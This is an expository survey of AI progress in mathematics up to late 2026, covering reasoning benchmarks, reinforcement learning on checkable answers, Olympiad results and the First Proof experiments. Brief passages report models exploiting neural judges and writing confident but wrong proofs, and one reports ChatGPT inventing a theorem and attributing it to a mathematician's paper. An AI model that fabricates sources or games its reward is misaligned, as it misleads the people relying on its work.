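The best-known study of this kind, from Apple, builds on GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, but the questions had been online for years and models might have seen them in training.

To check this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which produced 50 new tests of 100 questions. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a set in which each question includes a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, but five of them are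 a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The results for four of the 25 models were:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
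| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in a question hardly affected the stronger models, but adding an irrelevant detail lowered every model's score. Some models still failed after seeing eight correct solutions to the same question with different numbers and without the irrelevant detail.

### Does this mean that models cannot reason?

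Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to copy the steps of solutions in their training data. If so, models should fail on problems unlike any they have seen, and they could solve few open problems. Nezhurina and colleagues were more cautious. They called the models' reasoning fragile but did not conclude that it was absent, because when the stronger models answered correctly, their steps were usually correct too.

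The results from changing names and numbers are weak evidence for the strong conclusion. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made the statistical objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. If a model solves 95% of such questions in the long run, chance alone would typically move its score on a set of 100 by about two points. GPT-4o's scores on the 50 tests varied by about 1.9 points, no more than expected from chance. Many of the drops from the original questions to the new ones are also small enough to be chance, since the original score is based on only 100 questions.

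A later paper, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. It also found that many of the drops were statistically weak and attributed part of them to biases in the dataset, but it did identify some specific kinds of failure.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. But they argued that a solver who really understood a question would answer every version of it correctly, whatever the names, so luck should play no part. That standard seems too strict, because people who understand long division still make mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed that people would hardly ever make mistakes on these questions, but did not test any people.

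However, GPT-4o's drop from 94.9% to 63.1% on questions with irrelevant details is far too large to be luck. But those details may not test logic. School problems rarely mention anything the solver does not need, so a pupil might also wonder what to do about the small kiwis. Some of the questions are also ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and o1-preview left out the donated items.

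Other errors are harder to excuse because a careful schoolchild would not make them. In one question, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper at stated current prices, and the question adds that prices were 10% lower last year. It asks how much he should pay now, and the correct answer is $291. The o1-preview model took 10% off everything and answered $261.90.

The Alice puzzle is better evidence of a failure in logic, because its control questions rule out most other explanations. But people also fall for short questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known psychology question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many university students answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs five. Most of those students can reason, but they gave the first answer that came to mind and did not check it. GPT-4 often repeated the number of Alice's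 sisters, which looks like a similar mistake.

These experiments show that the models of 2023 and 2024 reasoned unreliably, and that a model could score well on a familiar test despite this. They do not show that the models only copied, because an unreliable solver can still find a correct argument that nobody has written before, especially if it can make many attempts and something else rejects the bad ones. GPT-f, the theorem prover in the previous section, already worked this way.

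### What newer models still got wrong

If language models could not reason at all, training them differently should not have helped much on puzzles like these. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Nezhurina and colleagues gave it a harder puzzle, about cousins. Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's sister has no children and six nephews and nieces in total. Her father's brother has two sons and five nephews and nieces. How many cousins does Alice's sister have?

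The solver has to notice that the nephews and nieces on both sides include Alice and her siblings. Excluding them leaves three cousins on the mother's side and two on the father's. The father's brother also has two sons, so Alice has seven cousins. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus solved fewer than 20% of such puzzles. The o1-preview model solved nearly all of them, regardless of the numbers used.

The improvement was uneven. The smaller o1-mini solved almost none of the cousin puzzles, despite good scores on standard tests. On another puzzle, about two overlapping groups of colleagues, o1-preview was right less than 60% of the time when the puzzle used one number and more than 80% when it used another. It scored 77.4% on Apple's questions with irrelevant details, higher than any other model. But it still made the same kinds of mistakes as before, using numbers it should have ignored and sometimes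 changing its answer when a change to the question made no difference to the logic.

These figures are for models from 2024 and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. DeepSeek-R1's results on the Alice puzzles also varied strongly with the numbers in them. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, people still often cited the Apple paper in 2026, when the newest model it tested was more than a year old. The Apple paper's results cannot show how often the models that solved open problems in 2026 made elementary errors.

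Better scores on the old questions would not fully settle that either, because the puzzles have been public since 2024 and developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released after the Alice puzzle was published and which did unusually well on some versions. A fair measurement would need new puzzles, control questions, and people taking the same test.

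Even rare errors matter in long arguments. A model that makes a mistake in one step out of 200, on average, would solve almost all school word problems. But if it never corrected its mistakes, it would complete a 200-step proof correctly only about 37% of the time. To reach 90%, it would have to make about a tenth as many mistakes, or find and correct most of them.

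## Late 2024 to 2025: training on checkable answers, from basic errors to Olympiad gold

By the end of 2024, developers had made language models much more reliable over long chains of reasoning by training them on checkable answers. This method, which is behind reasoning models, rewards a model for answers and proofs that a program can verify. OpenAI did not publish its recipe for o1, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, name this kind of training as the main driver of both o1 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

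### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from a base model, which is a language model that has only learned to predict text. It had 671 billion parameters. The training repeated one cycle:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer the developers know, with an instruction to write its working first and then a final answer in a set format.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts.
3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. A match earns a reward, and so does keeping to the format.
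4. The program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If four attempts are right and all keep to the format, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
5. A small change to the network's weights makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more probable and the tokens in the others less probable.

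If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. It therefore learns only from problems it can already solve some of the time.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 10,400 rounds of this, using 32 problems in each, for a total of more than five million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

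The model's working changed during training, even though the program never checked it. Attempts grew longer, and the model more often checked a line, dropped an approach and tried another. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Presumably, attempts in which the model caught its own mistakes reached the right answer more often, so training made such habits more probable.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the developers added thousands of readable examples, further training on selected solutions, and rewards for helpfulness. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero, so nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from training on checkable answers.

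Guo and colleagues deliberately did not use a second neural network to judge the working, because models learn to exploit the weaknesses of such judges. But rewarding only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound argument, and it requires problems with known answers, which excludes open problems.

### AlphaProof and Lean

A formal proof avoids both difficulties, because Lean can check it even when nobody has proved the statement before. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a system built on this kind of checking.

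The earlier theorem prover GPT-f had learned mainly from human-written formal proofs, which are scarce. Google DeepMind addressed this shortage by training its language model Gemini to translate problems into Lean. From about a million problems in ordinary language, Gemini produced 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, 2025), without proofs.

AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one. As in GPT-f, a language model suggested the steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. Whenever the search found a complete proof, the developers used it to train the language model, which could then handle somewhat harder statements. AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go the same way. A bad translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving a statement that didn't match the original problem.

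In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth in 19 seconds. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things. Two prominent mathematicians marked the proofs and gave them 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Of the 609 contestants, 58 won gold.

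AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than human contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Contestants have nine hours in total, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems. During that time it kept training by generating variations of the contest problem, proving them, and learning from the proofs until it could solve the original.

### Why small improvements can have large effects

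Even rare mistakes ruin most long proofs, so a small gain in reliability can matter a great deal. In a hypothetical proof of 500 steps, a model that never corrects its mistakes would succeed in 0.7% of attempts if it got 1% of steps wrong, and in 61% if it got 0.1% wrong.

A checker can achieve the same result without improving the model. Suppose it tests each block of ten steps, and the model rewrites a block until it passes. At the 1% error rate per step, a block is correct about 90% of the time, so the 50 blocks take about 55 attempts.

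| 500-step proof | Average number of steps written before success |
|---|---|
| 1% error rate, check only at the end | about 76,000 |
| 0.1% error rate, check only at the end | about 825 |
| 1% error rate, check every ten steps | about 550 |

Suppose a problem needs four ideas and the model finds each one once in 100 tries. If a checker can confirm each idea separately, the model needs about 400 tries. If the checker can only confirm the complete solution, the model has to find all four ideas in the same try, which happens once in 100 million tries.

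Progress is likely to jump when errors become rare enough for a whole proof to be correct, or when somebody finds a way to check its parts. It is likely to stall when a problem needs several improbable ideas whose value shows only when they are combined. Training can end such a stall suddenly by making each idea more probable. If a problem needs four such ideas and would take 100 million tries, making each idea ten times as probable reduces that to 10,000.

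Lean helps less with ideas than with errors. It can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. To check an idea separately, a person or program has to turn it into an intermediate statement whose proof would help prove the final result.

The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never notices them. Neither assumption is quite true, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, found that real models behave much like the example. They invented puzzles based on four algebraic systems, so that models could not recall answers from their training data. In one puzzle, a solver combines moves forwards and backwards along a line, with the distances written in base 7 using letters instead of digits. On chains of two to five operations, accuracy fell with each additional operation, roughly as if the model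 had to get every operation right separately.

### Right answers without proofs

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test meant to stay difficult after models had mastered school competitions. Its several hundred original problems cover areas of research mathematics such as number theory and algebraic geometry. More than 70 mathematicians took part, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Each problem has a definite, hard-to-guess answer that a program can check. At launch, no model solved even 2% of the problems.

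A month later OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all of the problems and solutions, as *Thinking Machines* recounts. OpenAI and Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI had held back 50 for independent testing. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but other people had little reason to rely on its figure.

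*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that in Epoch AI's results of September 2025, GPT-5 ranked first with 24.83% and o3 ranked fifth. These results are a reason for some caution about OpenAI's earlier figure for o3, but they do not show that it was false, because OpenAI may have given o3 much more computing power in its own test. Scores later rose quickly, and in May 2026 *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported 48% on the hardest tier.

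FrontierMath does not require proofs, which most leading models wrote badly in early 2025. In the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the best American school students write complete proofs for six problems. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), researchers gave the 2025 problems to 11 of the best reasoning models and marked their proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Many of the 11 models had excellent scores on the AIME.

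Much of this gap probably comes from how developers had trained the models. They rewarded correct final answers, even when the model had guessed. For example, a model asked for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers can work out that the first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, and guess that the answer is 1,000 squared. The guess is correct and would earn the full reward in training, but it would earn almost no credit on the USAMO, where the model would have to prove that the pattern continues.

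AI progress in mathematics did not plateau at problems with numerical answers, though *Proof or Bluff?*, published in March 2025, gave readers some reason to expect that it would.

### Gold at the 2025 Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached a gold-medal score on that year's IMO problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that the model had the same time limits as the contestants, read the official problems, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. It solved five of the six problems completely and scored 35 out of 42, which was the cut-off for gold. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini.

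These results were much stronger than AlphaProof's silver. Nobody translated the problems, and neither system used Lean or days of extra time. The results came four months after *Proof or Bluff?*, which tested different models.

Some of the evidence comes only from the companies. IMO markers graded Google's solutions, but OpenAI arranged for former medallists to grade its own. OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone could check them, but did not disclose how the model worked or how much computing it used. A model could also write thousands of proofs in parallel within the time limit and submit the best, which a human contestant could not do.

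Both systems failed to solve problem 6. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares, without overlapping, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

The minimum is 2,112 tiles. Leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4,048, with 2,024 strips on each side. That arrangement is optimal on 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 grids, but on a 4 by 4 grid it takes six tiles, while five are enough if a 2 by 2 tile goes in the middle and four dominoes surround it like the sails of a windmill. Extending this pattern to the full grid gives the minimum. A solver has to find the pattern and then prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles.

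This was a combinatorics problem, like the two that AlphaProof had failed to solve a year earlier. Three problems are too few to prove a general weakness, but they resemble the example with the four ideas, because a solver cannot tell from the diagonal arrangement that a very different one would be better, and small improvements to it do not lead to the better one.

### The bet on an Olympiad gold

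More than three years earlier, two well-known writers on AI risk had publicly disagreed about how likely this result was. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, expects AI to advance fairly smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone, considers sudden jumps more likely. After an exchange in November 2021, Christiano (2022) recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold in that contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

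Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money and agreed to score the bet in bits, which measure how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over the other. Yudkowsky thought a gold medal twice as likely as Christiano did, so he would gain one bit if an AI won it. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano also gave bronze or silver about a 20% chance, but a silver medal would not count, so AlphaProof's result in 2024 did not settle the bet.

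Yudkowsky and Christiano had not fully agreed on the deadline for their bet. Yudkowsky had spoken of an AI being able to win gold by the end of 2025, but Christiano, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, said he wanted to judge the bet by whether an AI built before the IMO could do it. The market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later resolved to "yes". A commenter on the original post notes that Christiano confirmed the result.

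Yudkowsky won, but on his stated number he had not predicted the gold either. One bit is also weak evidence about who understands AI better, and Christiano warned beforehand that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. The result says more about the speed of progress. Christiano had written that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. (Transformative AI roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.)

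His second forecast has attracted less attention and turned out well. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. To avoid arguments, he fixed in advance which problem would count as the hardest. It was usually problem 6, but would be problem 3 if problem 6 was in geometry, or if problem 3 was in combinatorics and problem 6 in algebra.

In 2024 this rule picked problem 3, one of the two that AlphaProof failed to solve, although it solved problem 6, which contestants found harder. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, which both systems failed to solve. Christiano had expected the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard method, to be very hard for machines. He was right about that up to July 2025, but he underestimated how well a system could do without solving them.

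### Does training only sharpen what the model already knows?

In 2025, some researchers argued that training on checkable answers had an inherent limit. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training, giving them up to 1,024 tries per problem and counting a problem as solved if at least one try was right.

The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when both had 128 tries. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

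Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its tries and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of tries and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single try has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But given 256 tries, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, which the trained model can no longer solve. On this view, training only sharpens the model by making its best existing solutions more probable, and which problems it can solve at all still depends on the base model.

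To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues looked at the school word problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. For 24 out of 25, at least one try contained correct working. They also found that a small model can gain new abilities by training on a stronger model's written solutions. The strongest models can't benefit from this because they have no better model to learn from.

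The first major reply, *ProRL*, came from Nvidia researchers in May 2025. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its base model never solved, however many tries the base model had.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how models can gain and lose abilities at the same time. If a model solves a problem in even one of eight tries, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem cannot add to what the model can solve in 256 tries, but it makes the model's attempts more alike. Most ordinary training is on such problems. In one experiment, a model trained on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its average score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try, and fell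 from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model became unable to solve a larger number of others, which hid the gain. When they trained a model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight, its score with 256 tries rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Because there were no correct attempts to reward, this training worked entirely by making wrong ones less likely.

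The gains were modest. Their best method raised the share of 2025 AIME problems solved at least once in 256 tries from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. It gained less than half a percentage point on each of the other three tests. A model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it. If the model succeeds once in 500 tries on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

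The experiment by Wang and colleagues is more convincing because they controlled exactly what the models practised. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of up to five. Of the tasks that the base models had failed in all 128 tries, the trained models could solve 22.6%, with an average success rate of 60% on those tasks.

This makes the dispute much less important, because a model that becomes more reliable at individual steps can solve problems it almost never solved before. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a ten-step chain about once in 170,000 tries. At 70% per step, it succeeds about once in 35. Strictly speaking, the base model could already solve the problem, but so rarely that nobody would have seen it do so. Yue and colleagues accept the more extreme point that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an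 astronomical number of tries.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) confirms that training can leave a model unable to solve problems that the base model sometimes solved. It also tests a method that protects against this, so the loss seems partly avoidable. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) agree with Yue and colleagues, but some of their results are evidence against that view. As they trained a model with about a billion parameters, its score on school word problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one try, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 tries. The second score should have fallen if training had narrowed what the model could solve. Their better evidence for sharpening is that the network's internal signals of a reasoning mistake became no clearer during training.

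These experiments all used small models, mostly with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the companies' largest models may behave differently. Yue and colleagues also applied their conclusion only to the training methods of the time. They suggested that more training, or letting models interact with an environment over many turns, might remove the limit.

Part of the argument still holds despite the replies. Training cannot reward an idea that the model never produces, so a problem that depends on one very improbable idea may stay out of reach for a long time. But developers raise this limit whenever they build a better base model, allow more tries, or find a way to check part of a solution.

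### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers at Apple, which also produced the study of school problems with irrelevant details, made a different argument for a ceiling in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave models puzzles that they could make gradually harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, from 7 for three disks to 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

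The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without working through a problem at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers concluded that longer working delays the collapse but does not remove the underlying limit.

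The best-known criticism, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing in its acknowledgements, but its objections still have to be judged on their merits. It objects that models can output only a limited amount of text, so a full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle may not fit. It also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, six pairs of people cannot all get across under the rules in a boat that holds three, so a model that failed to find a solution had made no mistake. Finally, the *Comment* argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi needs very many moves but one simple rule produces them all.

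The impossible puzzles were clearly an error in the test. The output limit explains only some of the failures, because models also failed on puzzles whose solutions were short enough to fit. When the Apple researchers put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. So the main difficulty was carrying out the method accurately for long enough, rather than finding it.

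Accumulating errors would produce this pattern. If a model makes a mistake in one move out of 1,000 and never corrects it, it completes the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten, and less than 2% with twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, though the model is equally reliable on each move at every size. The 2026 results of Wang and colleagues support this explanation. Accuracy in their puzzles fell in the same way as chains got longer, and training on single steps increased the length at which models failed.

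The collapse is therefore real, but it is a poor predictor of which open problems AI can solve, because mathematicians rarely carry out 32,767 routine steps by hand. They write a program instead, and the models of 2025 could already write one that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks.

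## Late 2025 to August 2026: the first open problems solved

The systems that reached gold at the 2025 Olympiad solved problems that their setters had already solved. By then, a different kind of AI system had begun to beat the best human results on some open problems. It searched for mathematical constructions, using a program to score each attempt even though nobody knew the best possible score.

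### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a short statement of the problem and a program that scores candidate answers. A language model then writes a program that produces a candidate or searches for one. AlphaEvolve runs that program, scores the result, and has the model modify the best-scoring programs, repeating this for many rounds.

One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, so mathematicians look for methods that need fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method needs 8 for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 7, and applying it twice gives a method for 4 × 4 matrices that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. Of the 54 matrix sizes it tried, it matched the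 best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve suits problems where the aim is to build an object with good numerical properties. In these problems, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a score can show that one candidate is slightly better than another, so small improvements can add up to a record.

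Even on suitable problems, a construction usually answers only half the question. AlphaEvolve's method shows that 48 multiplications are enough, but not that 47 are too few, which would require a proof about every possible method. Such work also needs people, and *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes experts checking the calculations and reconstructing missing arguments.

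### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

Many of the open problems that AI companies tried next came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand questions before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and records which are still open.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. The website listed a problem as open if Bloom knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had only found existing papers that he did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

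Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is not evidence that a model can solve an open problem. Lean would not have prevented the mistake, because it can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it is new.

### The first new solutions

In January 2026 mathematicians accepted an AI solution to Erdős problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, ran the two AI systems involved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced the argument, and Harmonic's prover Aristotle turned it into a formal proof in Lean. People still had to work out which version of the question Erdős meant, search for earlier solutions and rewrite the Lean proof so that others could read it.

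Later that month, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they had run an AI system on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It settled 13. Eight of these turned out to have published solutions already, and the other five solutions, covering 0.7% of the 700 problems, seemed to be new. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

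Human attempts on the next problem were better documented. Will Brian and Paul Larson stated a conjecture in 2019 and could not prove it then or in several later attempts. Brian contributed it to a collection of unsolved problems run by Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, in which a program can check any proposed solution. In March 2026 it became the first problem in the collection to be solved by an AI. Epoch AI congratulated Barreto and Liam Price on the result in *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian had rated the problem as moderately interesting and thought a solution would suit a standard specialist journal, so it was a minor open problem.

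### First Proof

Announcements like these leave out most of the failures. Eleven mathematicians started a project called First Proof to find out how often AI can answer research questions. On 5 February 2026 they posted ten questions from their own work, most of them lemmas from larger projects (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). One was, roughly, whether every network contains a fairly large set of points that are only weakly connected to one another. The mathematicians had proved each answer in about five pages but had not put the proofs online. They posted the answers in encrypted form with the questions, and released them about a week later.

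They called this an experiment, not a benchmark, because it had few questions and no marking scheme. In their own tests, they gave public models one attempt at each of the ten questions, and the models wrote confident proofs for all of them. Only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, and a nearly identical proof of one of those turned out to exist already. A sketch of another answer was also online, but the models could not fill in the gaps.

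The companies reported better results from internal systems. OpenAI first believed that six of its ten proofs were probably correct, but in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) it withdrew one and lowered its count to at least five. OpenAI staff had sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked for more detail after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts.

Google DeepMind's system Aletheia worked without such help. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that it solved six problems and returned no solution for the other four. The experts they consulted, some with ties to Google, unanimously accepted five of the solutions, and five out of seven accepted the sixth. The researchers ran two versions of Aletheia and chose the better answer for each problem. Each version produced at least one proof that the experts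 rejected.

If both companies' counts are right, the two systems together solved at least eight of the ten problems. But the companies assessed their own work, and only one company's system worked without human advice.

The second batch, in June, removed most of these doubts. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves on ten new questions, with a limit of 24 hours. About 30 specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per question. The others were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to write, criticize and revise a proof.

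The third batch, whose results came out on 14 October, raised the maximum length of a question's human proof from eight pages in June to twelve. The table gives the systems' scores in all three batches. For June, proofs that needed only minor revisions are counted as correct.

| Batch | System | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Public models, one attempt | 2 |
| | OpenAI internal model, some human help | at least 5, by OpenAI's estimate |
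| | Aletheia, better of two answers | 6, by majority of Google's experts |
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 |
| | Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 |
| | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 |
| | Momus (Princeton) | 1 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 |
| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 |
| | MerLean | 4 |
| | Siege, using Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| | Humanize | 0 |

ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine suggests progress, especially as the human proofs could be longer, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the batches because both the problems and the marking changed. A low score can also come from leaving questions unanswered. Siege got three questions right in October, but *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that it answered only five.

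Results also depended on how much computing a system used. Before the June test, the organizers tried its ten questions on several models, including standard versions of GPT-5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. None solved any, but the Pro version later solved five. ProofCouncil, which is built mainly on the Pro version, cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the Pro version alone, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). The ProofCouncil system might have scored seven if a fault in OpenAI's service had not stopped it from answering one question that the Pro version solved.

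According to the referees' reports, the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and skip the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. For a problem by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT invented a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's, and deduced the answer from it. But ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes with a new method that impressed the referees.

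Castelvecchi (2026) reported the June results in *Nature* under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. The headline is true in that people had solved all ten problems, but each had solved a problem from their own speciality, in their own time. Probably no single mathematician could have solved all ten in a day.

### The planar unit distance problem

First Proof's questions were lemmas. Between the first and second batches, an OpenAI model solved a much more famous problem: if you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart?

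Placing n points in a row, each 1 apart from the next, gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A large square grid gives nearly 2n, because each point inside it has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points. Erdős saw that some longer distances are more common in a grid. A point well inside the grid has 12 others exactly 5 away, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². So nearly 6n pairs are 5 apart, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes all these distances equal to 1. The distance √1105 gives nearly 16n pairs, because a point well inside the grid has 32 others at that distance.

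With larger grids, the number of pairs per point grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. If he was right, then for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs would be below n raised to that exponent once n was large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is roughly n^(4/3).

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, in which the number of pairs exceeds n^(1+δ), where δ is fixed and above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026).

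The construction generalizes Erdős's grid. A grid point with coordinates a and b can stand for the complex number a + bi, and the number of directions depends on how primes factor among such numbers. For example, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes, while the model kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems. The argument works roughly like this:

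1. Take a number system in which each number corresponds to a point with f complex coordinates.
2. Find many numbers whose coordinates all have size exactly 1. Adding one of them moves a point by a distance of 1 in every coordinate.
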